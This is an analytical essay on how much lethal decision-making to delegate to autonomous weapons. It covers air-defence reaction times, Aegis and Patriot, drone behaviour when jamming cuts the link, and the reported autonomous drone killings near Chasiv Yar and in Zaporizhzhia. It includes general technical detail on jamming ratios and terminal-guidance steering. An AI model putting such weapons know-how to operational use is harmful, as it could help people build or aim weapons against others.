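Jet-powered Shaheds reach up to 500 km/h, according to Reuters, and the newest may reach 1,000 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that by August 2026 Russia was building more jet-powered attack drones than propeller-driven ones (Kyiv Independent, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that at 500 to 700 km/h a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible, which is consistent with the table.

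The interceptor needs 49 seconds to fly its 5 km however fast the attacker is, so doubling the attacker's speed more than halves the time left. Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, the teams that shoot at drones from vehicles, from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. A similar fixed delay probably explains why the time falls tenfold when the drones are only three or four times faster. For example, a team that detects a drone 4 km away and needs 18 seconds to get ready would have 60 seconds left if the drone flies at 185 km/h, and 6 seconds if it flies at 600 km/h.

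A large group of attackers can leave too little time to check them all, even when each one is slow. If a person needs r seconds to check each contact and has T seconds to decide about a group that arrives together, that person can check T/r contacts. At 20 seconds per check, one person can check 12 propeller drones in four minutes, but only three jet drones in one minute. Russian strikes now usually open with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys, followed by tens of cruise missiles, according to Breaking Defense (2026). They don't all reach the same place at once, but a command post that faced 100 jet drones in the same minute would need more than 30 people to check them.

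A bridge, by contrast, is a fixed target that will probably still be there tomorrow. A staff can therefore take months to decide whether to attack it, unless something else sets a deadline, such as an enemy column about to cross.

### A break-even model

A shortage of time does not by itself settle who should decide. A crew might still be right to wait for a person's judgement, even if some attackers get through as a result, because the machine might shoot down too many harmless aircraft. The following model is only an illustration of this trade-off. It uses six quantities:

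- q is the chance that the approaching object is hostile.
- d is the added chance that a hostile object gets through because the defence waited for a person.
- L is the loss if it gets through.
- m is the chance that the machine fires on a harmless object.
- h is the chance that a person fires on a harmless object.
- C is the cost of firing on a harmless object.

Waiting for a person costs q·d·L on average. Delegating to the machine costs (1 − q)·(m − h)·C, since only the machine's extra mistakes count against it. Delegation is therefore better when

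q·d·L > (1 − q)·(m − h)·C

Suppose waiting adds a 10% chance that an attacker gets through (d = 0.1), and the machine fires on harmless objects 2 percentage points more often than a person does (m − h = 0.02). Either failure kills 200 people (L = C = 200). If nine in ten approaching objects are hostile, waiting adds 18 deaths per object on average and delegating adds 0.4, so the crew should delegate. If one in a thousand is hostile, waiting adds 0.02 deaths and delegating adds about 4, so the crew should wait. The added deaths are equal when one object in six is hostile.

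Both d and h also depend on the time available. A person with ten minutes can call an aircraft by radio, look up flight schedules and ask another ship what its radar shows, but a person with ten seconds can do little more than read the label on the screen. So h rises as time shrinks, and d usually does too. Once the person is no more accurate than the machine, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or negative, and waiting brings no benefit at any value of q.

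Christi Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues in *Trust in the Machine* (2019) that this already happens, and that a person in the loop may cause errors instead of preventing them. Montgomery cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's computer had classified it correctly. This one case shows that people can do worse than the machine when hurried, but not how quickly h rises as time runs out.

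The model leaves out at least two practical problems. It treats each mistake as separate, but a software fault can make a machine repeat the same mistake until someone stops it. It also doesn't account for ammunition, and a machine that fires at every decoy may harm nobody but leave the defenders without interceptors when the cruise missiles arrive.

### Peacetime and wartime settings

On a peacetime patrol, nearly every contact is an airliner, a merchant ship or a friendly aircraft, so q is tiny and waiting is the better choice under the model. C may also be much larger than the number of people aboard the aircraft. Montgomery notes that China could mistake an accidental shot by an American ship in the South China Sea for an attack, increasing the risk of war. In wartime, if friendly and civilian aircraft have left the area, q may be close to 1 and delegation is the better choice.

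Montgomery objects to the peacetime setting with a fictional scenario. The destroyer USS Nitze sails past a Chinese-held reef with its weapons set to require an operator's permission. Missiles approach at three times the speed of sound and are less than five seconds from impact when the crew sounds the alarm. Montgomery blames the slow reactions of the people in the loop. But if only one contact in a thousand is hostile, waiting is still better on average, even though it loses the ship in this story. The scenario is more persuasive about timing, because a crew chooses its settings before it knows that a war has begun. The probability that a contact is hostile, q, can jump from 0.001 to 0.9 faster than anyone can change those settings.

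A crew could reduce this risk by letting the machine fire without human approval only at contacts flying just above the sea at three times the speed of sound. No airliner flies that way, so q is high for such contacts even in peacetime.

Even in war, q can be low. In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Montgomery reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects. With q at one in 4,000 and the other values unchanged, delegation is better only if the machine makes fewer than one extra mistake per 40,000 harmless aircraft, or about one in the whole 30 days. A ballistic missile leaves so little time that d may be closer to 1 than to 0.1, which would raise the limit to about ten mistakes.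 This calculation is crude, since many of those aircraft presumably never came near a Patriot battery, but it suggests that a machine needs to be extremely accurate in a crowded sky and that an extra error rate of 2% would be far too high.

### What deployed defences delegate

Operators of Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, distinguish between kinds of contact by writing "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a contact's position, speed, course, altitude and reply to an electronic identification signal. One rule might make the system engage any fast, low object that is heading for the ship and has not identified itself as friendly. Crews write the rules before a deployment, using intelligence about likely threats, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. Depending on the settings, Aegis can then detect, classify and engage a target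 without further human action. Sailors monitor every stage, and a key-operated switch can disable the missile launchers.

Accounts differ on how much captains delegate to Aegis. Montgomery reported in 2019 that the Navy deliberately required a human decision before launch. Operators told Montgomery that this decision belonged to the commanding officer, and that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire by itself, partly because they did not fully understand how the rules interacted. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a looser practice, in which the commander selects doctrines that give the machine more freedom against some threats than others, rather than approving every intercept. Both accounts could be accurate, since Aegis allows either arrangement and a captain under regular attack has more reason to delegate.

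A Phalanx gun searches, tracks and fires by itself within limits set by its crew. The crew can still order it to hold fire or switch it off, but its targets are only seconds away, so a veto is of little use once the gun has a target. In practice, the important human decision is whether to leave the gun in automatic mode while friendly aircraft are nearby.

The US Army has used a land version of Phalanx to protect bases from rockets and mortars. A mortar shell fired from 3 km away at 45 degrees is in the air for about 25 seconds, but it follows an arc that no aircraft would fly, so a radar can distinguish it from an aircraft quite reliably and predict where it will land. In this kind of defence, the machine can detect, track and aim, while an operator makes a final check that no friendly helicopter is in the line of fire.

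Patriot, the Army's larger air-defence system, uses speed, altitude and transponder signals to classify objects. In its automatic mode in 2003, it selected and engaged targets while its crew watched and could intervene. Montgomery explains that Army doctrine called for this mode, and had junior soldiers with limited experience operate the system, because Patriot had a specific mission in a limited area. After Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, commanders told crews to stop using the fully automatic modes, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, the crews could also physically disable the system. If a faulty weapon had been out of their reach, they might have had to wait until it ran out of ammunition.

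Ukraine's interceptor drones delegate different parts of the task:

- In June 2026 the defence minister described a system that had automated 95% of an interception. The operator still watches the targets, picks one and orders the attack, and the drone then flies to it, recognises it and homes in, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди" (відео перехоплення)* (2026).
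- Octopus does not need a person to approve each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. People set the rules of engagement beforehand and supervise the system as it works.
- LITAVR can take off and chase a target by itself, and РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів (відео)* (2026) presents it as the first fully autonomous interceptor of its type. That label describes how it flies, and does not settle whether a person chooses the target.

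The system announced in June uses terminal guidance and keeps a human in the loop, although the headline about it describes drones that shoot down Shaheds by themselves. The operator no longer has to fly the interceptor and so has more time to choose targets. Delegating the flying can therefore make it easier to keep a person choosing the targets.

By 2015, at least 30 countries had air and missile defences with human-supervised automatic modes, according to Defense One. Governments have accepted these more readily than other autonomous weapons, and the model helps to explain why. The intended targets are missiles and drones, so a correct shot kills no one directly. C is also small if a mistaken shot destroys only a friendly drone. Reducing C from 200 lives to 1, to allow for falling debris, lowers the break-even q from one in six to about one in a thousand. The defenders also know the area,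 can keep their own aircraft out of it, and are usually close enough to switch the weapon off.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifically permits operator-supervised weapons for urgent defence, especially of fixed installations and of ships or vehicles under saturation attack. A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defence can handle one by one. Limits on where and at what these defensive weapons may fire still matter, because a missile from an Aegis ship or a Patriot battery can destroy an airliner by mistake, even when fired in defence.

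### Could the defender have had more time?

But crews often run out of time because of decisions someone made months earlier, and the choice of sensors is the clearest example. A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile 3 metres above it from at most about 23 km. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, that limit is about 230 km. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance, the crew gets nearly 13 minutes of warning instead of just over a minute. Ukraine already combines airborne and ground radars, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*.

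A faster interceptor also leaves more time to decide. Against the 500 km/h drone in the table, an interceptor missile that flies at 900 metres a second would leave 102 seconds for tracking and deciding, compared with 59 seconds for the interceptor drone. But Euromaidan Press puts the price of such missiles in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor drone costs a few thousand. Using missiles is therefore very expensive when hundreds of drones attack.

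Where commanders put their ships also affects how long crews have to decide. In CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea*, a US admiral said that American ships there operate within range of enemy weapons and must be ready to fire at a moment's notice. Keeping them further away would give their crews more time, though it might leave merchant ships unprotected. In Task & Purpose's account of the destroyer USS Carney, the crew had only seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

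Staffing and maintenance affect how much a crew can do with those seconds. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it was "a miracle" if the same team stayed together from basic training to deployment. The captain also described false radar traces that look like something racing towards the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Sailors who routinely dismiss these traces could dismiss a real missile, so the radar settings need to suit the local temperature and the sand in the air. A well-prepared crew can probably decide better in 38 seconds than a poorly prepared one can in a minute.

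Defenders of delegation reply that the attacker also affects how much time there is to decide. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) reports that Russia often uses jet drones against Ukrainian cities only a few hundred kilometres from the launch sites, because the drones have enough fuel to fly most of that distance at high speed. A city cannot gain time by moving further away, and an attacker can respond to better sensors by sending more drones, which usually cost much less than a new radar. The Cipher Brief argues that, in a saturation attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can cause more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set in advance.

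This reply is strong for a mass attack by jet drones and for any missile that leaves only a few seconds. More staff can check a large group of slow drones in parallel, but thirty officers watching one missile at three times the speed of sound still have only six seconds. The reply is weaker for propeller drones, which may leave four minutes each. With interceptors that fly themselves, enough operators could often still choose the targets, unless the attackers arrive in very large groups. The objection is also strongest when a government is deciding what to buy, because it can still pay for radars and crews. A captain with a missile 20 km away can use only what the ship already has.

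## What happens when the link to the operator is cut?

A warship's crew works a short walk from its guns and can nearly always reach the switch. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine may be 15 km away from it and can see and steer only over a radio link, so someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do if the link fails. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces describes a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front line in which drones make movement close to suicidal. The Lieber Institute reports that jamming there routinely cuts operators off from their machines.

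### Why links fail

A jammer only has to be stronger than the operator's signal at one place, the drone's receiver. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the operator use similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

J/S = (P_J / P_O) × (d_O / d_J)²

where P_J and P_O are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_O are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit with equal power, and the jammer stands beside a target 10 km from the operator. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. With 1 km to go, the jamming is 81 times stronger than the operator's signal, and with 500 m to go it is 361 times stronger. The link therefore tends to fail in the last stretch, when small steering corrections matter most. Frequency hopping, in which the radio changes channel many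 times a second, lets the drone get closer before this happens. GPS signals come from satellites some 20,000 km up and are far weaker than either transmitter, so a drone under jamming often loses its position as well as its pilot.

Terrain can cut the link even if the enemy does nothing, because drone radios need a fairly clear line between the two antennas. Over perfectly flat ground, an operator with an antenna 4 m high loses contact with a drone 20 km away once it drops below about 8 m. Trees, buildings and hills usually block the signal much sooner. This affects drones attacking vehicles, which always end their flight near the ground, and ground robots, which stay there for the whole journey.

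Communication is harder underwater. Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. Even at 1 MHz, far below the frequencies that drones use, a signal loses almost two thirds of its amplitude every 25 cm. Sound travels for kilometres, but it moves at about 1,500 metres a second and cannot carry useful live video that far. An operator who sends a question to a vehicle 15 km away waits 20 seconds for the answer.

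### Five things the machine can do

| When the link fails, the robot can | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Return home | It may not find the way without GPS, and it can lead the enemy to its operator |
| Hold its position | Its battery runs down, or the enemy destroys it while it waits |
| Continue the stored plan | The plan may no longer fit the situation |
| Finish an attack on a chosen target | Nobody can call the attack off |
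| Choose a new target | It may attack the wrong thing, and nobody would see it happen |

A robot that returns or holds gives up its task, at least for a while. If it continues a stored route or finishes an attack, it carries out a decision that a person has already made, which is dangerous if the facts behind that decision have changed. A robot that chooses a new target makes more of the decision itself, because no person has decided to attack that object.

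Designers can also combine these responses. A drone might keep to its route for two minutes, in case the link comes back on the far side of a hill, and then turn for home. But any rule that makes a drone abandon its task gives an enemy who knows the rule a reason to jam the link. A jammer protects a target about as well as a gun would if the drone turns back when it loses contact, but it is nearly useless if the drone carries on. This argument, which has little to do with whether machines judge better than people, is much of the military case for autonomy in Ukraine.

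Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, so a drone that flies straight back to its launch point after losing its link may reveal its operators' position.

### How terminal guidance finishes an attack

Terminal guidance is the usual answer for small attack drones. Details differ between products, but a typical attack goes like this:

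1. The operator flies the drone by video until a target appears on the screen. Software may draw boxes round objects that look like vehicles.
2. The operator places a box over one object and confirms it. This is the lock-on, and it is the last decision that needs a person.
3. The software stores the image inside the box and looks for the best match in each new video frame, updating the stored image as the target grows larger.
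4. The software converts the target's movement across the picture into steering. Under a common rule, proportional navigation, the drone turns N times as fast as the direction to the target is changing, with N usually between 3 and 5. If that direction stays constant while the drone closes in, the two are on a collision course and no turn is necessary.
5. When the link fails, the software repeats the matching and steering until impact.

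Human control often ends hundreds of metres from the target, as the Lieber Institute notes. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 m, and a person on foot can walk about 25 m in that time, so a street that looked empty to the operator at lock-on may have someone in it at impact. Gunners accept a similar risk with every artillery shell, which they cannot recall and which is often in the air for longer.

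Operators would like to lock on before the jamming gets bad, but a distant target may be too small in the camera image to detect reliably. A six-metre truck seen from the side, through a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, spans about 8 pixels at 500 m and 19 at 200 m. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. With a 30-degree lens, the truck would span about 29 pixels at 500 m, but the operator would see much less of its surroundings.

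Smoke or a tree can also hide the target after lock-on. The software can then hold its course or search for the target again. If it searches, it relies on a preset threshold for how closely an object must match the original target. That threshold can determine whether the drone finishes the attack the operator chose or selects a new target, since a loose setting may let it dive on a different truck.

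Public data on how well these systems work is poor. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure comes from a seller and measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. It doesn't measure how many drones hit their targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said anonymously that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. But the officer was describing the search for targets, which terminal guidance leaves largely to a person. That is probably why armies adopted terminal guidance first.

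On cost, Euromaidan Press reports that most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. A more capable one, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, costs several hundred dollars according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Whether a module is worth buying depends on how many more hits it brings. If a drone costs c and the module m, and the module raises the hit rate from p₀ to p₁, each hit becomes cheaper when

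p₁ / p₀ > 1 + m/c

If a drone costs $500 and a module $300 (round numbers, for illustration), the module lowers the cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate by more than 60%, say from 30% to over 48%. This leaves out the pilots' time and the danger they face while launching extra drones, both of which favour the module.

It is equally hard to establish how widely guided drones are used. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%, but that figure does not separate guided drones from hand-flown ones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both sides had until recently used machine vision at scale only for this last stage.

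### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel along the cable as light, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam or detect, and a hill does not block the picture. The pilot can watch until impact and can still turn the drone away in the last second.

Fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The Lieber Institute says the war in Ukraine has left the requirement that a person approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead", but concedes that fibre can preserve it. Given the National Guard's figure, the claim looks too strong, at least for short-range attacks.

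A fibre-optic drone can fly no further than its cable, and each extra kilometre of cable leaves less weight for the battery or the warhead. Branches can snag the cable, vehicles can cut it, and a cable lying across a field can reveal where the pilot is. An army that wants autonomy to overcome jamming can often use fibre instead, but fibre doesn't ease a shortage of pilots. A member of a National Guard drone unit said that training a pilot to a basic level takes at least three months (Goncharuk, 2025, *Chasing True AI Autonomy*), and a pilot with a cable still flies one drone at a time. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons one operator could direct several strikes at once.

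### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Both terminal guidance and fibre leave the choice of target to a person. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about an attack in which nobody made that choice. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut in mid-2024. In the retelling by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the drones made a preset flight of 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" and searched for targets themselves.

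The ten drones described in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) had no link to an operator and no video. The article quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit one truck.

The claim rests on one person, who makes drones for a living. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably won't, since its rules prohibit the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). But Kokhanovskyy described something awkward for the government at an event hosted by Ukraine's own embassy, which makes it a little less likely that he made it up. The inspection afterwards is weak evidence. It could find bodies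 and a wrecked truck, but on a front under constant fire it could not establish what had hit them unless someone had also photographed the area just before. An attack without a data link is also hard to prove because the weapon may leave no video or operator's log behind, as Small Wars Journal points out.

If the account is true, the commander's judgement covered an area and a period of time. It may have been sound if the only people there were Russian troops. But the situation can change in ten minutes, and nobody would have been there to accept the surrender of a soldier who wanted to give up.

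Tom's Hardware describes the mission as a one-off test. One academic took the attack as a sign that drones work better with people in the loop, but the government's prohibition could equally explain why the test was not repeated.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence about an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone experts examined wreckage from that drone and from other Molniyas that had struck the city. Meduza lists what they reported:

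- The drones carried video cameras but had no antenna for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of the group transmitted a radio signal.
- The drones contained Jetson Orin computers.
- A computer held images of the terrain, which a drone could compare with the ground below to stay on course.
- The code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

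The examiners could read the images and code because the module was unencrypted, as Katola (2026) also notes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. From this evidence they inferred that operators had programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, and that it then selected propane tanks by itself. The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building, and according to Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, it hit a wall and exploded. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that the three victims were sheltering close by.

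The missing antenna is the strongest evidence, because a drone that sends no radio signals could still receive commands if it had one. The radio silence and the missing antenna together make it very likely that nobody could steer or stop these drones after launch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

It is less certain that the machine chose the object. A list of target classes shows that the software could recognise such targets, but not that it selected one on this flight. The operators might have loaded the tanks' exact position or a picture of them, in which case the drone was homing on a target that people had already chosen. A record of what the camera detected in flight could settle the question. The wreckage also does not explain the crash, which could have been caused by a navigation error,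 a gust of wind or a failure to recognise the wall as an obstacle. Most of the evidence comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the New York Times photographed modules from two other drones, and its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

If the investigators are right, the attack combined a fixed plan with a narrow reaction. People chose the place and loaded the route, and the drone then selected an object there from a short list of target types. Nobody could respond to who was there, because the planners could not see the petrol station at the moment of attack, and software built to detect propane tanks might not detect a person standing beside one. A 4D/RCS vehicle stuck behind an obstacle can refer the problem to a person, but this drone had no operator available.

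The drone's autonomy may account for only part of the harm, because someone had already picked a petrol station in a city as the target. A pilot flying the same drone over a working link might have steered round the building, or turned away on seeing people. But a pilot who carried out the order would have blown up propane tanks, which might have killed more than three people. If Russia had fired an ordinary missile at the station's coordinates, with no AI aboard, nobody could have called that off in its last seconds either. And if the same drone had gone to a fuel dump with no civilians nearby, it could have hit a wall there without killing any.

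The choice of target area put civilians in danger, and the lack of a link to the operator removed the last chance to spare them. The machine's choice of object and its failure to get past the building mainly affected where the explosion happened. Stored map limits like those the Lieber Institute proposes would have helped only if the people who loaded the route wanted to keep the drone away from civilians.

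Autonomy may still have made the attack more likely. It lets an attacker send waves of cheap drones at a city where jamming would otherwise stop them, and Ukraine believes Russia has been testing such drones on Zaporizhzhia since May. In public debate, people who treat both cases as settled can miss these distinctions. For example, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia together as proven killings in a call for treaty negotiations.

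### Robots that carry no weapon

Losing the link can matter little when hunting mines at sea. An underwater vehicle such as the US Navy's Mk 18 Kingfish follows a stored back-and-forth search pattern and records sonar images of the seabed. At 2 metres a second, scanning a strip 100 m wide, it would cover about 0.7 km² an hour. After it returns, people can study the images and decide which objects look like mines. A mine on the seabed will normally still be there the next day, so the delay seldom changes the decision. To destroy mines, several navies use the SeaFox, a small vehicle that carries an explosive charge to the mine while an operator watches through its camera over a fibre-optic cable.

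Resupply on land is harder, because shells and drones keep changing the route. Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. As of December 2025, people steered most such robots remotely, according to Goncharuk.

In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment ran its first supply mission with a robot that mostly drove itself. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), another system first travels the route and scans it with lasers to build a 3D model. The robot then follows the route while its cameras detect the road's edges and obstacles, so it combines a stored plan with reaction. It drove 93% of the 20 km by itself, and an operator took over for the other 1.4 km, for reasons Militarnyi does not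 report. If the robot could not have driven that stretch alone, jamming there would have stopped the mission, and the 93% figure is weak evidence of how it would cope without a link.

The Ukrainian company TENCORE sells a module that detects when a robot has lost contact entirely and carries on with programmed actions, since nobody can predict where on a route the jamming will start. The company's chief executive said in Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) that more than 20 of the kits have gone to combat units and that the company has scheduled 210 more. The 30% figure comes from a regimental commander's statistics, which the chief executive passed on. It refers to "assets" saved, and it is encouraging but anecdotal without a count of similar robots that made the same trips with no module.

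Casualty evacuation uses much the same vehicles, but here it is harder to choose what the robot should do after losing the link. A crate of ammunition can sit in a ditch until dark, but a wounded soldier may bleed to death there or die when an enemy drone finds the stationary robot. Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous systems, gives this as a reason for more autonomy. It is a good reason, although he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Driving on is also dangerous, since the robot may tip into a new crater with its passenger strapped down. The best rule may differ by direction. On the way out the robot is empty and can wait for the link. On the way back, continuing is more urgent because it has a passenger, and more likely to work because it has a fresh record of a route it has just driven safely. The regiment that ran the October supply mission plans to use its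 system for evacuation next.

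## When is it better to wait for a person?

Under the break-even model, waiting for a person helps only if the person is more accurate than the machine. A person is most likely to be more accurate when the target's status depends on context and there is time to find out more. Accuracy also matters more when a mistake is irreversible or the act could widen a war. In ground combat among civilians or friendly troops, targets are often ambiguous and mistakes irreversible, but there is not always time to find out more.

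### Three reports that agreed

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours. The force had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and hit two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

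Each report was reasonable. The intercepts showed that the enemy was near, but apparently not that the people on that part of the ridge were the enemy. The snipers and gunners saw movement, which could also have come from Rangers.

Agreement between reports is strong evidence only if the reports could have gone wrong separately. Suppose enemy and friendly troops are equally likely, and each report is five times as likely if the enemy is there than if friendly troops are. Three independent reports would raise the odds of the enemy being there to 125 to 1, or more than 99%. But if the intercepts led everyone to expect the enemy, and the snipers and gunners were watching the same movement, the three reports might be little stronger than one, which would put the odds at about 5 to 1, or 83%. A tired leader who hears three reports agree may not notice whether they are independent.

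Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Khowst. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where the surroundings are less confusing.

Khowst does not fit this conclusion well, because a person made the decision and got it wrong. A machine might also have helped a great deal, since a radio beacon can show where one's own troops are. But a machine that received only the same intercepts and images would probably have fired too, and sooner. The case therefore supports an independent check before firing more strongly than it supports human judgement as such.

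People often mistake civilians for fighters. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper took a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Bo (2025) replies that the contest between humans and machines is itself flawed, and disputes the claim that machines will be far more accurate. The Afghan figure supports Heller's view that real soldiers fall short of the ideal, but it doesn't show how a machine would have classified the girls or the farmer.

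### Why people are harder to classify than missiles

Height, speed and course are nearly enough to identify a missile. But a fighter and a civilian can have the same shape, temperature and walking speed, and the difference between them is often what they are doing and why. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

Fighters are also usually a small minority in a town, which makes even a fairly accurate machine dangerous. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has ten fighters, and a machine flags 95% of the fighters but also wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It would flag about ten fighters and 20 civilians, so about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be civilians.

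Surrender and injury are harder still to recognise, because they change a person's legal status without necessarily changing much about how the person looks. The laws of war protect a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, even if still in uniform with a rifle within reach. Raised hands can mean surrender, a signal to a friend or the start of a throw. Someone lying still may be unconscious or taking aim. Soldiers sometimes fake surrender to attack, so even a machine that recognised every white flag would have to judge whether the surrender was sincere. Engineers presumably have few recordings of real surrenders to train such a machine on.

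A person with time can gather more evidence. The crew of the Hudner tested a drone by turning the ship, and a soldier can test a stranger by shouting an order to stop and watching the response. A robot with a loudspeaker could also give the order, but a person or machine would still have to interpret the response, because a stranger who doesn't stop may be deaf, terrified or unable to understand the language.

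### Can a machine hold fire for longer?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a machine has no life to protect, so it can wait for better evidence where a frightened soldier would shoot. RAND's *Killer Robots* (2016), a commentary by a US Navy officer at the American research institute, also argues that a computer can weigh its inputs far faster than a person, without emotion or fatigue impairing its judgement, though it will still make mistakes. Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* goes further, arguing that well-designed autonomous weapons with suitable controls would improve the ethical use of force.

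At a checkpoint, using a robot can give a person more time to decide whether a car is a threat. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers the last 100 metres in about seven seconds, and a soldier at the barrier who suspects a bomb must decide while the car is still far enough away to stop. A robot standing there alone could let the car come right up to it. If the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier.

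A machine can wait at a barrier without risking a soldier's life. That is a good reason to put it there, but a weaker reason to let it decide. A person watching through its camera from a safe distance can wait just as long. Letting the machine decide helps only if the link fails or one operator has too many barriers to watch. A robot is also less able to wait when it is protecting people. A ship's gun can't let a missile come closer to make sure it is a threat, because that would endanger the crew.

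Holding fire also helps only if the machine can interpret the information it gains in the extra seconds, and if its commander has set it to wait. A commander with few robots left may set them to shoot early. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects on moral grounds to treating the absence of emotion as a safeguard. It points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, so removing fear and anger does not by itself make killing more restrained.

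### How automated forces could trigger each other

In a crisis, a mistake can escalate into a battle that no person on either side decided to start, even when every machine follows its rules. Suppose a patrol drone switches on its targeting radar to see a ship better. The ship's software classifies the signal as preparation for an attack and jams it. The drone's software treats jamming as hostile and calls in other drones, and the ship fires at them.

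A simple model separates the danger of responding too strongly from the danger of responding too quickly. If side A answers each act with one *a* times as strong, and side B with one *b* times as strong, the violence changes by a factor of *ab* after each side has responded once. It grows if *ab* is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. With *a* and *b* both at 1.2, ten responses make the violence about six times as intense. That takes 20 seconds if each response takes two seconds, and ten days if each takes a day.

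Speed does not cause the growth in this model, but it leaves nobody time to notice the pattern and change the rules. One side can stop the growth by showing restraint. If *b* falls to 0.8, *ab* is 0.96 and the exchange slowly fades, but side B then has to accept stronger blows than it returns.

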